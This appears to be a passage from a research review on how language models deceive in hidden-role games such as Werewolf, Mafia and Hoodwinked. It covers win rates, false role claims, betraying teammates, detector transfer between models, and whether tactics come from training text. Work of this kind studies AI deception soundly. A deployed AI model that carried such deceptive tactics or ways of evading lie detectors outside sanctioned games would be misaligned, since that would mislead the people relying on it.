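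The ablation also does not show how the modules affected lying, because Bauer reports the concealment score by model, not by module. The agent reasoned step by step only before game actions such as votes and wrote its chat messages directly, so any effect of that reasoning on what it told the other players was indirect.

The two fascist roles again show that win rates are a poor measure of deception. In Bauer's main comparison, the same model won 84.6% of its games as Hitler but only 33.3% as the ordinary fascist. Hitler can win by behaving like an agreeable liberal until the others elect him, while the fascist has to mislead them more actively, so the Hitler games alone would overstate the model's skill at deception.

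### Speaking order, limits and repairs

The harness also affects which lies a wolf can tell, but researchers rarely vary it on purpose. Xu, Yu and colleagues had players speak once a day in a fixed order, from Player 0 to Player 6. A wolf in the first seat has to decide whether to claim to be the seer before anyone else has spoken, and it can't answer an accusation until the next day. A wolf in the last seat hears every other player's claims before speaking and can contradict the real seer.

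Because the speaking order is fixed, wolves that tend to kill Player 0 on the first night also tend to remove the first speaker. Shuffling seat numbers and speaking order separately would show whether the wolves choose their target by number or by speaking position.

Other harnesses assign speaking turns differently. Bauer shuffled the order and gave each player one message per round of discussion. Agarwal and colleagues had agents bid for turns and broke ties in favor of players whom others had mentioned, so an accused wolf got more chances to defend itself.

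In *Beyond What to Say*, agents decide when to speak. The software rates each thought from 1 to 5, and an agent needs a rating of at least 4.0 to speak when the floor is open and 4.3 to interrupt. The researchers compared these agents with a version that spoke 30% of the time when the floor was open, and asked ten people to evaluate 60 recorded games. The test covered the quality and timing of the dialogue, so it can't show whether freedom to stay silent makes an agent lie less.

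Limits on how much agents can speak also matter. Agents in *Beyond What to Say* may speak four times a day and must use the last statement to announce their vote, which leaves three for making and defending a false claim. A longer debate allows more questions, so a deceiver needs more lies to keep the story consistent, but it also allows more ordinary conversation. The number of lies could therefore rise while the share of statements that are lies falls. Costa and Vicente's longer discussions changed deceivers' scores about as much as their much shorter prompt did, so the effect of discussion length may be considerable.

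Repairing faulty outputs can directly change the number of lies counted. Agarwal and colleagues replaced malformed outputs with "conservative defaults" so that differences between agents would reflect strategy rather than formatting. But the model didn't choose those default moves. In another game in the NeurIPS competition, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced every invalid action with cooperation, so an agent that tried to betray a partner but got the format wrong appeared to cooperate.

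Suppose, for example, that two models both lie in 30% of their statements, but 20% of the second model's outputs are unreadable and the harness records these as honest. If the unreadable outputs contain lies as often as the others, the second model's measured deception rate is 0.8 × 30% = 24%, so it looks more honest than the first only because it is worse at formatting.

Errors can distort rankings as well. In the final stage of the Secret Mafia competition, half of the 882 games contained at least one invalid action. The top agent among the small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, which left little time for deception. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges that these rankings mostly show which agents survived other agents' errors.

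The software around a model may affect whether that model appears in the results. Nakamori and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 70B in *Werewolf Arena* but gave up because it could not play properly. Fauchard and colleagues later ran hundreds of games with the same model on the same platform. The modules added in the earlier study may have made the task too hard, or the later team may have handled faulty outputs better.

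To test the harness directly, an experimenter could start from saved games in which a wolf is about to speak. They would keep the model and prompt fixed, vary the speaking order, the speech limit and the repair rule one at a time, and use the game's record to count false role claims and false inspection reports. Repeated runs with nothing changed would show how much these counts vary by chance.

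## Changes of model and of model version

Unlike the harness, the model changes often, because companies keep releasing new ones. A common claim is that more capable models deceive better. If so, findings from older models would understate how well current ones deceive. The earliest evidence comes from a 2023 murder game.

### Four models in a locked house

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had four OpenAI models play a text game based on Mafia and Among Us. The players start in a locked house and must find a key to escape, but one of them is secretly a killer. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement, then vote on whom to banish.

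Each of the four models played the killer against innocent players controlled by each of the four models, for 50 or 100 games per match-up. The table shows how often the players banished the killer, so a lower figure means the killer did better. The models run from the least advanced, GPT-3 Ada, to the most advanced, GPT-4.

| Killer | Against GPT-3 Ada | Against GPT-3 Curie | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Average |
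|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 31% |

O'Gara compared each pair of killer models by how well they did against the same innocent model. Four killer models make six pairs, so four innocent models give 24 comparisons. The more advanced model did better in 18 of them.

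Sixteen of those 18 wins came from comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the two GPT-3 models, and the newer models won all 16. In the other eight comparisons, which compared Curie with Ada or GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the more advanced model won twice, tied once and lost five times. The data show one large improvement after GPT-3 and no clear trend before or after it.

O'Gara acknowledges that GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on most measures, but summaries of the work can omit this. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that killers run by GPT-4 got away more often than those run by smaller models. That is true of the GPT-3 models but not, on average, of GPT-3.5.

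The more advanced killers may have avoided banishment by lying better. Players who had not seen the murder, and so had only the discussion to go on, voted against them less often in 19 of the 24 comparisons. But the more advanced killers also usually waited longer before their first murder, and in 79% of comparisons they let more innocent players escape. Since the killer is supposed to murder everyone, they were better at avoiding banishment but not clearly better at the whole task.

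Another result in the same study changed with the model. When Curie played the innocents, eyewitnesses to a murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one, possibly because the killer had talked some of them out of what they saw. GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses voted correctly every time, with or without discussion. O'Gara's introduction presents the 12-point drop as a general finding, although it comes from Curie alone.

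### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

Later tests cover many more models and mostly rank them by wins. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a Werewolf benchmark that the French start-up Foaster.ai built and ran. Seven models played a six-player version with two wolves and an elected mayor. In each game, one model controlled the wolves and another controlled the village.

The article gives ten games per role for each pair of models, but the total of 210 games fits ten per pair, since seven models form 21 pairs. Each model therefore played 60 games, 30 of them as the wolves. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%).

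GPT-5 also had a "manipulation rate" of 93% on both the first and the second day, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% to 44%. The rate is the share of days on which the village voted out a villager while the model played the wolves, whether or not anyone lied. On the first day, two of the five or six living players are wolves, so a random vote would remove a villager 60% or 67% of the time. Gemini's 60% is no better than that, and GPT-5 was the only model whose wolves clearly did better than chance.

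Foaster turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, used the same kind of rating for Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which an evil team protects its leader, the Demon. Patel ran 386 games, with each team made up of copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap converts into a win rate as follows:

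1. 430 / 400 = 1.075.
2. 10^1.075 ≈ 11.9, so the odds are 11.9 to 1 in Astra's favour.
3. 11.9 / (11.9 + 1) ≈ 0.92, or 92% of games.

Patel gives the same 92%. But a model's rating depends on its games against every opponent, so its results against any one of them can differ from the prediction. In Foaster's test, the ratings imply that GPT-5 should have won about 87% of its games, ten percentage points below its actual win rate. Elo ratings usually start equal and change a little after each game, so 60 games may have been too few for them to settle.

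An overall rating also combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars. Foaster rated the two roles separately, and Kimi K2, which came sixth of seven overall, was nearly tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro for second place as a wolf (1,168 to 1,163). Astra's lead in Clocktower could likewise owe much to its play on the good team. Patel attributes the progress since February to coherence over long games, coordination and strategic reasoning, all of which help both teams.

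The Kaggle Game Arena ranking, which had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on top, has the same problem. The board Kelly describes dates from 22 January 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since. Google makes Gemini and owns Kaggle, which isn't evidence of bias, but a ranking by an outside group would be more convincing. Kelly reports a large gain over the Gemini 2.5 generation in chess but gives no such comparison for Werewolf.

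These rankings make it likely that the strongest recent models win hidden-role games far more often than models from a year or two earlier, but they don't show that the newer models lie more. *Four Bridges* (2026) examines how readily models deceive in another multi-agent game.

### The same deceiver against other opponents

How often a model wins as a wolf depends on which model plays the villagers. Costa and Vicente have the best data on this, because they had ten models each play the mafioso in 100 games against each of the five models that ran the other two players. The table gives the wins for six of the ten, and the last row averages all ten.

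| Mafioso | Against DeepSeek V3.1 | Against GPT-4.1 Mini | Against GPT-5 Mini | Against Grok 3 Mini | Against Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 58 | 40 | 20 | 51 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 57 | 43 | 15 | 48 | 37 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 14 | 47 | 49 | 8 | 59 | 35 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17 | 34 | 35 | 7 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11 | 37 | 26 | 7 | 45 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 35 | 20 |
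| All ten models | 16 | 42 | 35 | 9 | 49 | 30 |

Changing the opponent affected the number of wins about twice as much as changing the deceiver. Average wins ranged from 20 to 40 across the ten deceivers and from 9 to 49 across the five opponents. A researcher who tested Grok 3 Mini only against itself would conclude that it can hardly deceive anyone, but it was the best of the ten deceivers against Mistral 7B.

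The models' ranking as werewolves can also change with the model running the village. DeepSeek V3.1 won 30 games and Grok 3 Mini won 14 when DeepSeek ran the village, but Grok won 49 and DeepSeek 40 when GPT-5 Mini ran it. Only the first gap is too large to put down to chance, so more games are needed to confirm the reversal.

Weak opponents can make lying almost unnecessary. In 69.9% of the games in which Llama 3.1 8B played the detective, it never revealed its role, so the mafioso had no detective's accusation to answer.

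Costa and Vicente fit their results with one formula,

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where p is the mafioso's chance of winning, m is its skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two. Suppose the detective is one unit better than the mafioso. With an attentive villager (v = 2), the mafioso wins 12% of the time. With a less attentive one (v = 0.5) it wins 38%, and with a villager who ignores the difference (v = 0) it wins half its games.

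The formula predicts fairly well, with a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points on combinations of models that Costa and Vicente left out when fitting it. It implies that the better of two deceivers stays better against every opponent, as long as v is positive. If more games confirmed the reversal between DeepSeek and Grok, that would count against the formula.

The paper finds "no uniform advantage for larger models". Grok 3 Mini, a lightweight model, deceived about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, averaging 35 wins to Sonnet's 36. GPT-4.1 Mini did no better than Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

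Mini-Mafia and Clocktower require different skills, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Clocktower ranking. Mini-Mafia lasts one day, limits each message to 200 characters, and fixes the night's events in advance, so a model that is good at keeping a story consistent for days has little chance to show it. Costa and Vicente also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so their result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

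### Different models, different styles

Two models that win equally often may still lie in different ways. Cui and colleagues give the most detailed comparison, but they compare wording rather than lies.

The wolves used more emotional wording than the villagers, almost entirely because they used the word *tai* ("too") more often. This difference grew between the first round and the third or later rounds for 9 of the 12 models, and doubled for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.245 to 0.508. It shrank for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and nearly disappeared for Kimi K2.5, falling from 0.187 to 0.031.

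The difference grew in nine of the 12 models, which is weak evidence of a general pattern. If it were equally likely to grow or shrink in each model, it would grow in nine or more of them about 7% of the time. An analysis of all the models together gives somewhat better support (p = 0.0285), but only surviving wolves can speak in the later rounds, and they may have talked differently from the start.

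Wolves run by DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max used less emotional wording than villagers in both periods. However, Cui and colleagues compared each model's wolves with villagers run by all 12 models, so the difference may arise because DeepSeek and Qwen use *tai* less in any role. Comparing each model's wolves with its own villagers would show whether this is the reason.

The researchers also sorted the wolf side's statements into three groups by their most prominent feature: aggression (57% of statements), persuasion (26%) or logic (17%). A statement's group depended strongly on the model that wrote it. The groups overlapped heavily, so they are better read as tendencies than as types of liar.

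These differences matter for detecting lies. Cui and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each model's statements to tell the wolf side from villagers. On average, the classifiers correctly classified 95.9% of their training statements and 52.7% of statements by other models, which is close to chance.

The drop exaggerates how much the models differ, because a classifier can partly memorise its training statements and so might also do badly on new games played by the same model. If it got 60% right on those, most of the drop would come from memorising rather than from differences in style between the models. The 52.7% result still suggests that a detector built for one model may be useless for the next.

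### New models in new games

When a newer model gives a different result from an older one, the model is seldom the only thing that has changed.

| Source | Game | Measure | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gara | Hoodwinked | how rarely players banish the killer | GPT-3.5, narrowly |
| The Decoder, on Foaster | six-player Werewolf with a mayor | Elo rating over both sides | GPT-5 |
| Costa and Vicente | four-player Mini-Mafia | wins as the mafioso | DeepSeek V3.1 |
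| Kelly, on Kaggle | Werewolf | an "equilibrium rating" | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Patel | Blood on the Clocktower | Elo rating over both teams | GPT-6 Astra |

Researchers have good reasons to build a new test. If a model wins 58 of 60 games, its successor can hardly do better against the same opponents. Old software also has limits that suited old models. O'Gara allowed statements of at most 50 tokens, about 40 words, and cut the earliest turns when a game became too long for GPT-3. Keeping those limits would handicap a current model, but lifting them would change the test.

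Researchers can't always keep settings the same across models. Costa and Vicente ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, except GPT-5 Mini, whose temperature users can't set.

Details such as speaking order can matter more than the model version. GPT-5 Mini won 28.4% of its games as the mafioso and GPT-4.1 Mini won 25.2%, a gap of 3.2 points with a 95% interval from about −2 to +9. Mafiosos who spoke last won 6 points more often than mafiosos overall. A player's name also had some effect, with players called Bob winning 2.2 points more often than players called Diana. If one study tested the older model with a random speaking order and another tested the newer model always speaking last, the apparent progress could come entirely from the order.

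Repeating an old experiment exactly is often impossible because the model is no longer available. O'Gara published the code for Hoodwinked, but OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-3 Ada and Curie. It has also withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 on which Xu and colleagues based their claim that deception emerged without instructions. If a new team ran the same code on a current model and found no camouflage, it couldn't tell whether the change of model explained the difference or the original result had been a fluke.

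Vague model names add to the problem. O'Gara lists "GPT-3.5 Chat" and "GPT-4" without a version date. Costa and Vicente give dated names for their two Claude models, but for DeepSeek they give only "deepseek-chat", a general name that the company can reassign to a newer model. They ran three small models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families on their own machine, so anyone with the same model files can run those three again.

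### Successive versions in one set-up

No study appears to have run a fixed Werewolf set-up on successive versions of a model and counted the lies. Cui and colleagues come closest. In their experiment with single statements at fixed points in recorded games, they gave identical prompts to an older and a newer model from each of two companies. The table shows how much each wolf description raised emotional wording compared with the villager description.

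| Model | Wolf speaking as a villager | Wolf avoiding suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +0.114 | +0.116 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (newer) | +0.093 | +0.075 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.074 | −0.024 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (newer) | +0.074 | +0.007 |

The first description had a similar effect on both generations. In DeepSeek, the effect of the second went from a small decrease to almost nothing, but without intervals for each model we can't tell whether that difference is real. At most, the experiment suggests that a habit of wording carried over from one version to the next.

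Foaster tested two versions of Kimi K2, the original and an update from September 2025. The rating as a wolf hardly moved, from 1,168 to 1,172, while the rating as a villager rose from 1,091 to 1,162. Yet Foaster describes the two versions' play as wolves quite differently. The original made bold false claims, such as pretending to be the witch. The update rarely did so and tended instead to turn on its own partner to win the village's trust. Foaster gives no counts for either habit, so this is only an impression from reading games. If it is right, the update changed the model's usual form of deception but hardly affected its success as a deceiver, and a ranking based on wins would not have shown the change.

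Patel's games also include two versions of Claude Opus, 4.6 and 5.5, playing under the same rules. Someone could compare how the two versions lie by checking their statements against the record of each game.

A proper test would keep the prompts, the harness and the village's model fixed and change only the model that runs the wolves. The village should run on a model that the researchers can download and keep, so that they can use the same opponent years later. That model should also be neither too weak nor too strong. Against Grok 3 Mini, all ten models that played the mafioso in Costa and Vicente's study won 20 games or fewer, and against Mistral 7B they all won between 35 and 59. GPT-4.1 Mini separated them best, with between 20 and 58 wins.

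With 500 games per version, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in win rate. The researchers could also count lies in the same games. They would have to run the older version before its developer withdraws it.

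## Human Werewolf play in the training text

A finding can survive a change of model because both models learned from the same text. People have written about Werewolf and Mafia online for more than twenty years, in strategy guides, forum games and transcripts. A model trained on this material could claim to be the seer without reasoning about why the claim would help, much as agents in the investigation games showed the habits of fictional doctors and detectives.

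### What people have written

Mafiascum, an English-language forum for playing Mafia and discussing its theory, opened in 2002. It had six million posts by the time de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) described it in *The Mafiascum Dataset*. They collected 685 games and merged each player's posts in a game into one document. This gave 9,676 documents averaging 3,940 words, or about 38 million words in all. A day in these games usually lasts two weeks, so players have time to argue at length. The forum's archives also list the players' roles, so a model trained on them could learn which posts the Mafia wrote. The dataset also circulates among researchers, and *UNIDECOR* (2023), a combined collection of deception data, describes it.

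The Japanese site Werewolf BBS also has a large archive. Tsunoda and Kano (2021), in *人狼知能開発のためのドメイン特化事前学習モデルの作成* ("Creating a specialised pretrained model for Werewolf AI"), downloaded all 7,249 of its games, which contained 16.4 million statements.

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), a paper from China, draws on about 18,800 nine-player games recorded on an online platform, with some 6,000 hours of speech. It adds nearly 1.4 million characters of strategy advice from websites and scanned Werewolf books.

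Televised games are another source. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, transcribed more than 80 games from the Chinese programme *Panda Kill*. They report over 100 hours of video and 32.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of speech. These figures are inconsistent, because 32.4 million tokens in 100 hours would be 90 tokens a second, and at the reported average of 390 tokens per speech, each game would need about 1,000 speeches. The true total is probably nearer one million tokens.

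### Public text and training text

None of this shows that GPT-5 or Gemini learned from these games, because their developers don't publish the full training text. The clear cases of models learning from human games are specialised systems whose builders collected the games themselves. Tsunoda and Kano trained two small language models on the Werewolf BBS archive. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trained a Werewolf model on 331 games that 17 expert players had annotated, containing about 545,000 tokens of speech. Deep Wolf, the agent in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023), learned from 48 games by 15 people.

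Studies that do no training of their own can't rule out the influence of human play either. Xu and colleagues used the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 without further training, but OpenAI had already trained it on a large amount of text, which may have included Werewolf games.

Anyone can check whether a forum appears in some of the public collections that developers have used. Willison (2023) used a *Washington Post* tool to find his own blog in C4, a filtered copy of much of the web. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides web addresses from three such collections, including C4. Finding Mafiascum there would show that some models could have been trained on it, but not that a particular commercial model was. Nobody appears to have published such a check for Mafiascum or Werewolf BBS.

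### Tactics a model could have read about

Nagayama, Abe and colleagues, in *Strategies for an Autonomous Agent Playing the “Werewolf game”*, describe two basic strategies for a wolf. It can pose as a seer or a medium (a player on the village's side who learns whether an exiled player was a wolf), or it can hide among the ordinary villagers. Posing gives the wolf influence but attracts attention.

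Language-model agents falsely claim to be the seer, but programmers had supplied that claim to several of the agents described earlier. Prompts can also contain less obvious tactics. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* reports that the agent that won a 2023 natural-language Werewolf contest had a separate goal for each role, and its goal as a wolf was to target a seer. A researcher should therefore check whether a tactic was in the prompt before attributing it to the training text.

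Hiding is at least as common. In sample games from *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), two wolves speak without committing themselves to anything. One, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, promises to study speeches and votes "rather than locking in a judgment". The other, running on GPT-4.1, says, "I will not reveal my role for now".

Saying little may not help a wolf. Nagayama and colleagues analysed 431 games from Werewolf BBS and found that wolves won 74% of games in which the most talkative wolf made at least 101 statements and the seer made at most 80. When the wolves talked least, they won only 9%. However, the site limits players to 20 statements a day, so a wolf can't reach 101 before the sixth day. Much of the difference could come from survival, since a wolf exiled early has less time to talk.

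A wolf can also accuse its own teammate, hoping that the village will trust it once the teammate turns out to be a wolf. *人狼ゲームにおける人狼の役職推定を用いた身内切りの検討* ("A study of betraying teammates in Werewolf using role estimation"; Akamine, 2021) describes an earlier test by Goto, which used programs from a 2017 competition. Goto had a wolf pose as the seer and expose its partner on the first day, and the wolves' win rate fell by about 40%.

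Human players sometimes vote against their own teammates. De Ruiter and Kachergis cite a Mafiascum member's finding that, in games for new players, Mafia were as likely as townsfolk to join a successful vote against another Mafia member. The clearest report of a language model doing something similar is Foaster's description of the updated Kimi K2 turning on its partner to win trust.

Wolves also try to get the seer to come forward. In a game log from Xu, Yu and colleagues, a wolf opens the first day by proposing that everyone focus on "finding the Seer and Doctor", supposedly to help the village. If those two reveal themselves, the wolves know whom to kill. Song and colleagues call similar lines from Werewolf-playing agents shallow and formulaic.

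Human players also use less familiar tactics. Ito and Grimbergen (2017), in *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, found them deliberately attracting votes to themselves, which the Werewolf programs of the time did not do. Adding this tactic to a program raised the wolves' win rate by 5%.

### How models compare with people

The detector that Kao and colleagues used found at least one mafia member slightly less often in model games than in human games. The human games came from a collection of 44, for which researchers recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Kao and colleagues left out 16 games in which players did not vote or had technical problems.

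The detector also identified both mafia members less often in the model games (8.09% of attempts) than in the human games (12.64%). The table shows how often it identified at least one mafia member, by the number of days of play it was given. The last column gives the success rate of random guessing in a ten-player game after ruling out the players the mafia killed at night.

| Days read | Model games | Human games | Informed guess |
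|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 38% |
| 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 42% |
| 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 46% |
| 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 52% |

Kao and colleagues write that the result is consistent across days, but on the fourth day the detector did better on the model games. Few games lasted that long, so this reversal could easily be chance.

They also argue that the length of the model transcripts did not impair the detector, because its accuracy rose as it processed more days. But later days also add information from votes and deaths, and the deaths alone raise the success rate of an informed guess from 38% to 52%. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the length of the transcripts made detection harder.

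On the question of copying, the detector's explanations are more interesting than its scores. It described an innocent bystander's attempts to redirect suspicion as "typical of mafia behavior", which Kao and colleagues attribute to what it had learned about Mafia in training. That is plausible, and it suggests that a model can know common beliefs about how the game is played.

Song and colleagues compared models with much stronger human players. They turned decisive moments from *Panda Kill* into questions with nine possible answers, one of which described what the winning side's most valuable player did next. The questions covered five skills, including deception. In a separate test, models had to vote and identify the opposing side using only what was public at that point in the game.

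| Model | Average on the five skills | Deception | Same vote as the human player | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61% | 54% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 53% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 60% | 50% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 23% | 36% | 50% |

Random guessing would score about 11% on the five skills. Even GPT-5 nano scored nearly three times that, although the paper describes it as close to random. Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead is doubtful because Song and colleagues used that model to write the questions and the wrong answers. It came second and fifth of the 15 models on the other two tests, where it had no such advantage.

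A high score means a model often chose what one successful player chose. The move was on the list, so the model did not have to generate it, and an equally good alternative would count as wrong. The games are also on YouTube and Bilibili, so a model's training text might have covered some of them.

When Song and colleagues replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, the skill scores of six models changed by between −5.5% and +1.0%. Word-for-word memory of the programme therefore probably contributed little to the scores, though this is only a rough check, and a model could still remember the events of a game from a recap.

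The two studies also compare models with very different people. Kao and colleagues' players were recruits who typed about six words at a time, while those on *Panda Kill* gave long speeches on television. Styles can change even within one community. Veteran Mafiascum players told de Ruiter and Kachergis that bursts of unfiltered thoughts had replaced structured debate. A model could resemble one of these groups and not the others.

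### Good players can reach the same tactics separately

A model can play exactly as a strategy guide recommends without having learned from the guide. *Abstraction of Optimal Strategy in “Are you a Werewolf?” by Reinforcement Learning* (Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that learned from 100 million games against itself, with no human games to imitate. The program discovered that wolves should sometimes kill nobody when five or seven players are left, a tactic that expert human players also use.

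Killing nobody at night can improve a wolf's chance of winning. Suppose five players, one of them a wolf, start the day and exile a villager. If the wolf kills somebody that night, three players vote the next day. If it kills nobody, four do. Either way, the wolf wins if it survives that vote. When votes are random, its chance of surviving is two in three with three players and three in four with four.

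The researchers still based the program's possible statements on human play and decided which roles it could claim. In a follow-up, *Design of Agent in “Are you a Werewolf?” using Reinforcement Learning*, Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba also caution that the earlier strategies suited only the opponents the program had trained against.

The false seer claim can follow from logic alone. Osawa and Satoh, in *Analysis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by Three Players*, analyse a game with one villager, one wolf and a seer who knows who the wolf is. Everyone makes one statement at the same time, and then everyone votes. If the seer regards a draw as a loss, the seer should name the wolf. The wolf's options are then as follows:

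- If the wolf makes no claim, the villager hears one accusation, believes it and votes for the wolf.
- If the wolf claims to be the seer and accuses the villager, the villager knows that the claim is false and votes for the wolf.
- If the wolf claims to be the seer and accuses the real seer, the villager hears two conflicting claims and may believe either.

The wolf doesn't know which of the other two players is the seer, but claiming to be the seer can only help. A model that makes the claim here may have reached it by reasoning.

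In Kajiwara and colleagues' larger game, by contrast, the wolves did best when they all posed as villagers. The village then won 20.9% of games, compared with 36.9% when a wolf posed as the seer. A model that claimed to be the seer when playing a wolf in both games would seem more likely to be following a habit. Shared mistakes are generally better evidence of copying than shared good moves, because two players who each reason about the game are less likely to arrive at the same mistake than at the same good move.

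### Playing differently is not proof of reasoning

In *Time to Talk* (2025), a language model joined Mafia games with human players and won about as often as they did, both as mafia and as a bystander. Yet a simple classifier could tell its messages from theirs with a score of 0.98. This difference in wording doesn't show that the model's tactics were original, because it could have used familiar human tactics in its own words.

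Differences between human and model play can also come from the rules or the harness. *The Werewolf Among Us* (Jonnalagadda and Jones, 2025), a student project at the University of Colorado, found that model villagers won 57.9% of their games and human villagers 37.4%. The models also made far more direct calls to action than the humans did. But the project had only 19 model games, and the 163 human games had different roles and a single round of discussion. Jonnalagadda and Jones acknowledge that their prompts and bidding system may have encouraged the calls to action.

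The opposite problem arises when a study has no human games. Cui and colleagues point out that without a human comparison, they can't say whether the differences they found between wolves and villagers are specific to language models. People given the same roles might show the same differences.

### What a direct test would need

*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between the output of OLMo, a family of language models, and the models' full training data. An experimenter could have OLMo play the wolves and check each of the wolves' statements for such matches.

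A long match with a forum post would be good evidence that the model copied the wording, but a short match such as "I am the seer" would be weak evidence, because anyone making that claim might use those words. The experimenter should therefore also count matches in villagers' statements, as a baseline. The search would still miss a tactic that the model had learned from a guide and reworded.

A better test of tactics would be to train two models on the same text, but with everything about Werewolf and Mafia removed for one of them. Both would then play after receiving a full explanation of the rules. If the model trained without the Werewolf and Mafia text made false seer claims just as often, it did not need the guides to do so. But removing every relevant text would be difficult, because spy novels and discussions of Among Us also describe how impostors behave.

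Tsunoda and Kano made a broadly similar comparison, though not to study deception. They tested their two models, trained on Werewolf BBS, against one trained on Japanese Wikipedia. After further training on labelled examples, all three sorted Werewolf statements into 44 types, such as seer claims and inspection reports, with 99.0% to 99.2% accuracy. Training on thousands of games evidently gave almost no advantage in this task. But the labelled examples alone may have been sufficient training for it, and recognising a seer claim is much easier than deciding when to make a false one.

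An easier version could use *Multi-agent KTO*, since its 331 training games are known. Researchers could compare how its model plays as a wolf before and after training, and check whether the tactics that became more common were also common in those games. This would show how strongly human examples can shape a model's lies, but not how much such examples had already influenced the original model.

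Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on deception in Werewolf. Changing the rules, as *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) does by adding a Jester role, can make familiar tactics a poor fit for the game, so such experiments do not require searching or retraining a model.

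## Tests that separate strategy from imitation

If a rule change makes a familiar tactic harmful to the player using it, an agent that works out its moves from the rules should drop the tactic, while an agent that only repeats familiar tactics should keep using it. Suppose a new rule requires the moderator to check every seer claim and announce the result before the vote. A false claim would then expose the wolf who makes it, so a wolf that still makes one is probably following a habit.

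Such a test can mislead whether or not the agent changes its tactics. An agent that keeps using a harmful tactic may have overlooked the new rule or reasoned badly about it, while one that drops the tactic may have read about the rule, since people have written about many variants of Werewolf.

### A player who wins by losing the vote

Mittal added a Jester, who wins only if the village votes to exile it, in which case everyone else loses. In ordinary Werewolf, villagers do well to exile whoever looks most suspicious, and a wolf can safely join in if the suspect isn't its partner. Adding the Jester makes both habits dangerous, because the suspect may be the Jester.

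The games ran on a modified version of the WOLF software, with six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester. Mittal removed the seer, whose inspections would have given the village reliable information. One model played all ten roles in each game. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons from earlier games. After each game in this half, the model wrote down tactics for the next Jester to use or avoid, and no other player saw these notes.

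The table shows the results of ten games under each set-up. The last column gives the number of games in which at least one wolf voted for the Jester on the first day.

| Model | Lessons | Jester won | Villagers won | Wolves won | A wolf voted for the Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
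| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | | 33 | 22 | 5 | 25 |

The players voted the Jester out in 33 of 60 games, or 55%. Mittal's abstract gives 60–70%, but only four of the six set-ups fall in that range.

The prompts for the villagers, the doctor and the wolves included a warning that a player who seemed too suspicious might be the Jester, so the models did not have to work out this danger themselves. Mittal concludes that the models acted on suspicion without considering what each player wanted.

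### What the villagers and the wolves could have known

This conclusion is doubtful for the villagers. Suppose they can pick out the three suspicious players but can't tell the Jester from the two wolves. They win only if they exile both wolves before the Jester, which would happen in about 33% of games if they chose among the three at random. The villagers in the experiment won 37%. Refusing to exile anyone would not help, because the wolves would keep killing at night.

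The same calculation explains most of the result of a control experiment. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of matching games with a Jester. If villagers reason well but can't tell a Jester from a wolf, we would expect adding a Jester to cut their win rate from 100% to about a third.

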